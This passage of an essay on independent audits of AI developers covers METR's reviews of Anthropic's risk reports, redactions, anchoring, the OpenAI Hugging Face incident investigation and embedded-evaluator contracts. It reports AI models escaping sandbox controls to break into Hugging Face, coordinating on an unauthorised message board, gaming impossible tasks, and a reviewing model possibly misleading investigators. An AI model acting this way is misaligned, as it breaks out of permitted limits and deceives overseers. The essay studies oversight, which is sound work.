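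Five of the 16 employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which it had learned from Anthropic. METR still agreed with the company's conclusion because its own tests and the model's months of public use supported it, but said that Anthropic's evidence alone was inadequate.

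In its next report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models act against human intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight.

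METR had much more access for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But even after reading Anthropic's opinion, METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed by then.

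### Who controls what METR can publish

Anthropic could influence what the public read because it decided what to cut from its own reports and, under a confidentiality agreement, reviewed METR's text before publication.

METR mostly supported the cuts to Anthropic's reports. In 2025 it judged that they reasonably balanced commercial secrecy and openness, and it persuaded the company to summarise some of what was removed. For the Opus 4.6 report, it thought all five cuts were defensible but said that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

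Anthropic's power over METR's own text was broader. For the first review, they had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. For the later reviews published up to October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It never did, and the only redaction was to a minor point about the model's training, which METR reworded. But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows that a harsh enough draft might be blocked.

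Even then, the several developers covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The largest redactions came in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and it estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this and includes a table of the important evidence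 it could and couldn't discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator or a second reviewer bound to secrecy, who could check whether METR's conclusions followed from what it saw.

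### How a first number pulls later ones

Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number seen beforehand. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, tested it on practising auditors. They asked one group whether more than 10 in every 1,000 audited companies had serious fraud among their senior managers, and another whether more than 200 did. When both groups then gave their own estimates, the first group's averaged about 17 per 1,000 and the second's about 43, although the number in the question was not evidence of how common fraud was.

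An auditor who moves towards a developer's risk estimate may be reasoning correctly, because the developer's staff know the model well. But readers go wrong if they treat the auditor's figure as a second, independent opinion. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 2%, and an auditor working alone would have put it at 10%. If the auditor reads the 2% first and settles on 6%, a board member who averages the two reports gets 4%, instead of the 6% that two independent estimates would have given.

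METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warned that the staff survey might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do. The survey described its most important question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended more neutral wording.

METR's own reviewers faced a stronger cue because they started from Anthropic's full argument. METR's detailed accounts of the first two reviews don't mention anyone recording an estimate before reading that argument, and a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts of the first report. METR concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", exactly Anthropic's wording. That may only mean that METR was answering whether it agreed with Anthropic. METR also relied on its own evidence, including the weeks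 in which the public had used the model without a major incident. But without a recorded earlier estimate, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from reading Anthropic's argument first.

### Recording an estimate before reading the company's

Forensic scientists have a method for a similar problem. A DNA sample from a crime scene is often mixed or degraded, so an analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may read unclear marks as a match. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before they see the suspect's profile. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to other kinds of forensic comparison and proposed letting examiners revise a first judgement, but only within limits and with the change on record.

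An AI auditor could work in a similar order. It would first write down what would count as high risk and estimate the risk from public information and its own tests. The developer would then hand over raw internal evidence, such as test transcripts, incident logs and training records, and the auditor would make a second estimate. The auditor would read the developer's risk report and internal reviews only after that, then give a final estimate and explain any change.

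In the example above, such an auditor would record 10%, read the company's case for 2%, and perhaps settle on 7% because the company's data ruled out one route to harm. Readers would see all three figures and could judge whether that evidence justified the change. If the auditor dropped to 7% without citing anything new, readers could suspect anchoring.

Separating evidence from the developer's conclusions is harder in an AI audit than in DNA analysis. An analyst can interpret a crime-scene sample without seeing the suspect's profile, but much of the evidence inside an AI company is in documents that also state a conclusion. For example, the questions in the survey of Anthropic's staff revealed what answer the company expected. Someone would have to remove such passages before the auditor saw the documents, and if the developer did this, it could also remove inconvenient facts. The developer's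 choice of evidence would also hint at its opinion.

A standard list of requests would reduce both problems. METR's 2025 checklist was similar to one it had already used for OpenAI's GPT-5, so METR could have sent most of the questions before reading Anthropic's report. Auditors could also divide their staff. At first only a small METR team could see the confidential draft, and Anthropic later let METR share it with the rest of its core staff, who could have recorded their own estimates before reading it.

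Staging would also delay the auditor's help to the company. Anthropic corrected its claim about training because METR questioned it. An auditor who read the claim only at the end would find such mistakes later, perhaps after the model's release. A developer may therefore want a collaborative review while it can still change a model, and a separate staged review when it wants to assure outsiders.

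### Auditors have secrets too

A first estimate protects the auditor's judgement only if the developer can't influence it. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that both developers and evaluators need privacy. A developer wants to protect its model and trade secrets, while an evaluator wants to keep its test questions from anyone who could train a model to pass them. They find that existing arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly, and they look to cryptography and secure hardware for ways to keep both the model and the test secret.

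Such tools work better for a fixed set of questions than for a review of a company's reasoning, where the auditor has to ask about what it reads. METR and Anthropic staff discussed the reports in a shared chat channel, so the company, while still revising its text, could see which points worried METR. Information therefore leaked in the opposite direction, from the auditor to the developer. A well-meaning company will use this information to correct mistakes, but a less scrupulous one could use it to strengthen its argument without reducing the risk. An auditor could limit the leak by filing its first estimate with a third party and sending its questions in one batch.

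### Producing facts and weighing evidence

Secret test questions matter mostly to auditors who produce new facts, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes this job from weighing existing evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly weighed facts the company had supplied. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both jobs, since they require different skills and companies will probably produce most of the important facts themselves.

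Splitting the work this way would help reduce anchoring, because testers could measure a model's abilities without reading the developer's risk estimate. A different team could then compare their results with the company's argument. But METR could judge Anthropic's survey partly by comparing it with its own tests of the same model, and a reviewer with no independent facts would depend more heavily on the evidence the company selected.

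Shlegeris also asks what an assessor should do when a developer won't disclose something. The assessor can mark the developer down or make its best guess. Suppose three developers have security that deserves scores of 80, 50 and 20, and an assessor who knows nothing about a silent developer guesses the average, 50. The weakest developer then gains 30 points by staying silent. If the assessor instead gives silent developers zero, the weakest does better to disclose and score 20. Scoring silence as zero deliberately puts the same pressure on developers that Grossman's buyers put on a seller who left a box of apples unlabelled.

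The penalty also makes the scores less accurate. If the best developer stays silent to protect its defences, it gets zero instead of 80, and its employees will know that the assessor is wrong. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little. Shlegeris recalls that some Google DeepMind staff said this made them trust the ratings less.

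### Stating how much the auditor could check

An assessor can avoid part of this choice by publishing its best guess about the risk separately from a rating of how well it could check. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for that rating, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they consider the highest reached in practice as of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and assess the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, but an auditor at the fourth could rule out any significant deception by the company.

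METR's first review seems to fall between the lowest two levels, since METR had deep access but depended on Anthropic's good faith. With such a label, readers would have known that the "very low risk" conclusion was conditional on the company's answers being true. Labels like this would also discourage developers from refusing access, without requiring the assessor to exaggerate the danger.

Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR staff, want their standard terms of engagement to come with disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. METR would presumably have to disclose the free model usage it receives. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes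 regulators, would get the full text. Under those terms, someone outside Anthropic's management might have been able to check the evidence behind METR's November findings.

They also propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding expire once those conditions change. In its November review, METR assessed Anthropic's models as they were on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Recording separate estimates would lengthen that delay, unless the developer gave the auditor raw evidence while still writing its own report.

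## OpenAI's incident review and the embedded evaluators of 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports to check the company's estimate of what might go wrong, whereas at OpenAI it was called in after an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during hacking tests in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let outsiders investigate for a few days. By mid-September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer on a continuing basis.

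### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine how its models had behaved. Greenblatt took part under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. They planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

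OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the unauthorised message board that the models had used to coordinate. The reviewers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too, and they had to request records from OpenAI because they couldn't search its systems themselves.

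METR had recently said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and the interviews, but the models' training was outside their scope.

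METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because three people couldn't read that many transcripts in six days. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the model whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using a rival developer's model would have avoided that problem, but OpenAI might not have let its confidential transcripts leave the company.

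OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them only 30 quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. It also cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

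The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. In a footnote, they acknowledge knowing that a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. Rules about fees can't remove this pressure, because it comes from investigators wanting companies to keep letting them in.

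### What the request revealed

Outsiders learned almost nothing about whether OpenAI had a problem from its request for investigators. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI (2026) had confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

The scope revealed more, because OpenAI itself asked for one of the seven questions, which was whether the nature of the hacking benchmark had contributed to the models' behaviour. The other six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI's request suggests that it thought the test might be partly to blame. It had some reason to think so, since the models that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by accident. But a developer would also prefer this explanation, because replacing a faulty test is easier than replacing a model.

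The investigators agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although its models had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

OpenAI could have left questions out of the investigation's scope because it expected bad answers, but there are more ordinary explanations. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping to check what the models had done inside both companies' networks, and three people couldn't have investigated everything in six days. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning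 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So OpenAI disclosed at least one embarrassing subject that was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims.

California sued OpenAI in November, raising the question of a broader pattern again. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the METR report can't confirm or refute it.

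### Anthropic's pledge and the choice of Accenture

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

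Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed six days later. It describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they could report incidents. The first team will come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

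Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It says it is doing so because the work is important and urgent, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the money to come from governments or a pooled fund, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, the agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

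Accenture, which had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, could easily afford to lose the fee. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be about 0.3% of that revenue, far below the 10% or 15% that counts as a threat to independence in other fields. Faculty's managers might still worry about losing their largest contract.

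Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious concern. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If a damning report hurt sales of Claude, Accenture would lose business too. NPR notes that neither company's press release about the evaluators addressed this potential conflict.

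On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture would seem to fail that test, while METR would be more likely to pass. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence, citing its links to Anthropic employees and investors. METR responds that neither the developers nor their executives fund it.

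### The White House accord

On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord presented by President Donald Trump. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though CNBC (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC also reports that nobody had yet decided who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

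After the accord, hiring an auditor was weak evidence that a company was worried, and this was true of all six companies, not only OpenAI. A signatory that hired no auditor would stand out more than before, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether it was worried, confident or just slow. A company could also keep its promise by commissioning a single narrow audit.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

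Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI had published four areas for assessment and seven principles for outside assessors, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Setting the areas in advance reveals less information than writing a new list after each worrying result, but OpenAI still chose the areas.

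OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the date by which a California agency was due to recommend whether to place IVOs in developers' offices. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives further terms for three of the pilots. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow human intentions, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

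Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings, so thezvi considers this closer to contract work than to an audit.

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat system. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

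Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. It replied to critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. These are first contracts, which no law required OpenAI to sign.

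### How a standing contract changes the signal

A developer that hires auditors for separate reviews can reveal what it believes each time it decides whether to call them. Suppose its staff are seriously worried about a model in 3 months of the year, and it commissions a review in each of those months and in 1 of the 9 calm ones. Anyone who hears that a review has started can put the chance that staff are worried at 75%. If evaluators work there all year, the estimate stays at 25%, because they are present in the calm months too.

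This works because the developer commits itself before it knows which months will be worrying, but it stops working if the contract is short. When Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks end, OpenAI will have to decide whether to continue. If it renewed one contract right after an alarming test and let another lapse, people would look for a reason. OpenAI and Transluce have reduced this problem by stating in advance that they intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, so its start should not surprise anyone. OpenAI and METR still have to agree on the scope of a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and that scope could reveal something new.

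Changes to a standing contract can also leak information. Outsiders might notice if a developer suddenly asked for ten more cybersecurity specialists or ended the arrangement early. Inside the company, an evaluator would notice if staff stopped inviting it to a meeting it usually attended. A fixed term of several years, with a set team and a published reason for any early ending, would leave fewer clues. But it would also commit the developer to an evaluator that might turn out to be poor.

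The public learns less from a standing contract, but the evaluator learns much more. An evaluator that can read test results as they arrive and question the people who ran the tests doesn't need to guess why the developer called.

An embedded evaluator also gets to know the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that a name on the models' message board referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to one of the agents. For their first two visits they also had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. If they had left after the two days they had planned, they would have relied on the smaller set.

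Outside evaluators can have too little time to test a model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators states that at least 20 are often necessary. An evaluator already inside the company could start long before a release date.

The drawback of this familiarity is dependence. An evaluator that has built its research around one company's data would lose a great deal if the company asked it to leave. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free usage encourage it to stay on good terms with AI companies. People who work in the same office every day also make friends, which makes it harder for them to criticize each other's work as careless.

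Daily contact with staff also makes it difficult to form a separate opinion. An outside auditor can record its own estimate of a model's risk before reading the company's, but an embedded evaluator may hear the company's estimate in the first week. A worried safety team might make the evaluator too pessimistic, and a confident one might make it too relaxed. To counter this, colleagues outside the company could assess the same evidence without meeting the staff. Rotating the evaluators would also help, but each new team would have to learn the systems.

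### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, between Altman's promise and the November contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing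 the company's intellectual property. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gives a different account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. In the same statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

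Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but he could still have told METR something he wasn't allowed to share. OpenAI says it generally keeps such matters private, and it doesn't identify the information or the rule in its statements, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI signed in November. All three researchers still see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

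The dismissals may have made other employees more cautious, whichever side is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator.

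If staff are afraid to talk, an evaluator learns less from their silence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden problem, which five employees would know about. If each of them has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, the evaluator will hear about a real problem 83% of the time. If it hears nothing, it can lower its estimate from 20% to 4%. If fear cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 10%, the evaluator will hear about a real problem only 41% of the time, and silence lowers its estimate only to 13%.

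### Who may tell an evaluator what the company believes

A developer's employees may disagree about how dangerous a model is. The leaders approve the official estimate, but the people who trained or tested the model may think the danger is greater or smaller. An evaluator that hears only from staff the company picked will mostly learn the official view, which it could have read in a report.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

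OpenAI has good reasons for some of this. Employees know trade secrets and security details that have no bearing on an assessment, and a misunderstood remark shouldn't appear in a public report as a finding. The right to disclose a refusal discourages OpenAI from withholding confirmation too often. Apollo's terms also improve on those of the Hugging Face review by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

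The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. A worried engineer who isn't on the list has to tell OpenAI before talking to Apollo, and few people would want to do that after October. OpenAI would also learn who was worried, even if Apollo never found out why.

Anthropic let METR contact volunteers privately in 2025, but that had produced only one interview by publication. Privacy alone may not be enough to get people to talk. A developer could also tell all its staff in writing that they may discuss anything within an evaluator's scope, and make the evaluator responsible for keeping what they say secret. Employees would then know the limits in advance, and the company could still punish anyone who exceeded them.

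The evaluator could treat what it heard as a lead and look for supporting records, which Apollo's terms already allow, but it would need access to those records. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had argued on Slack about whether a model was safe, Apollo couldn't look up the argument and would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it.
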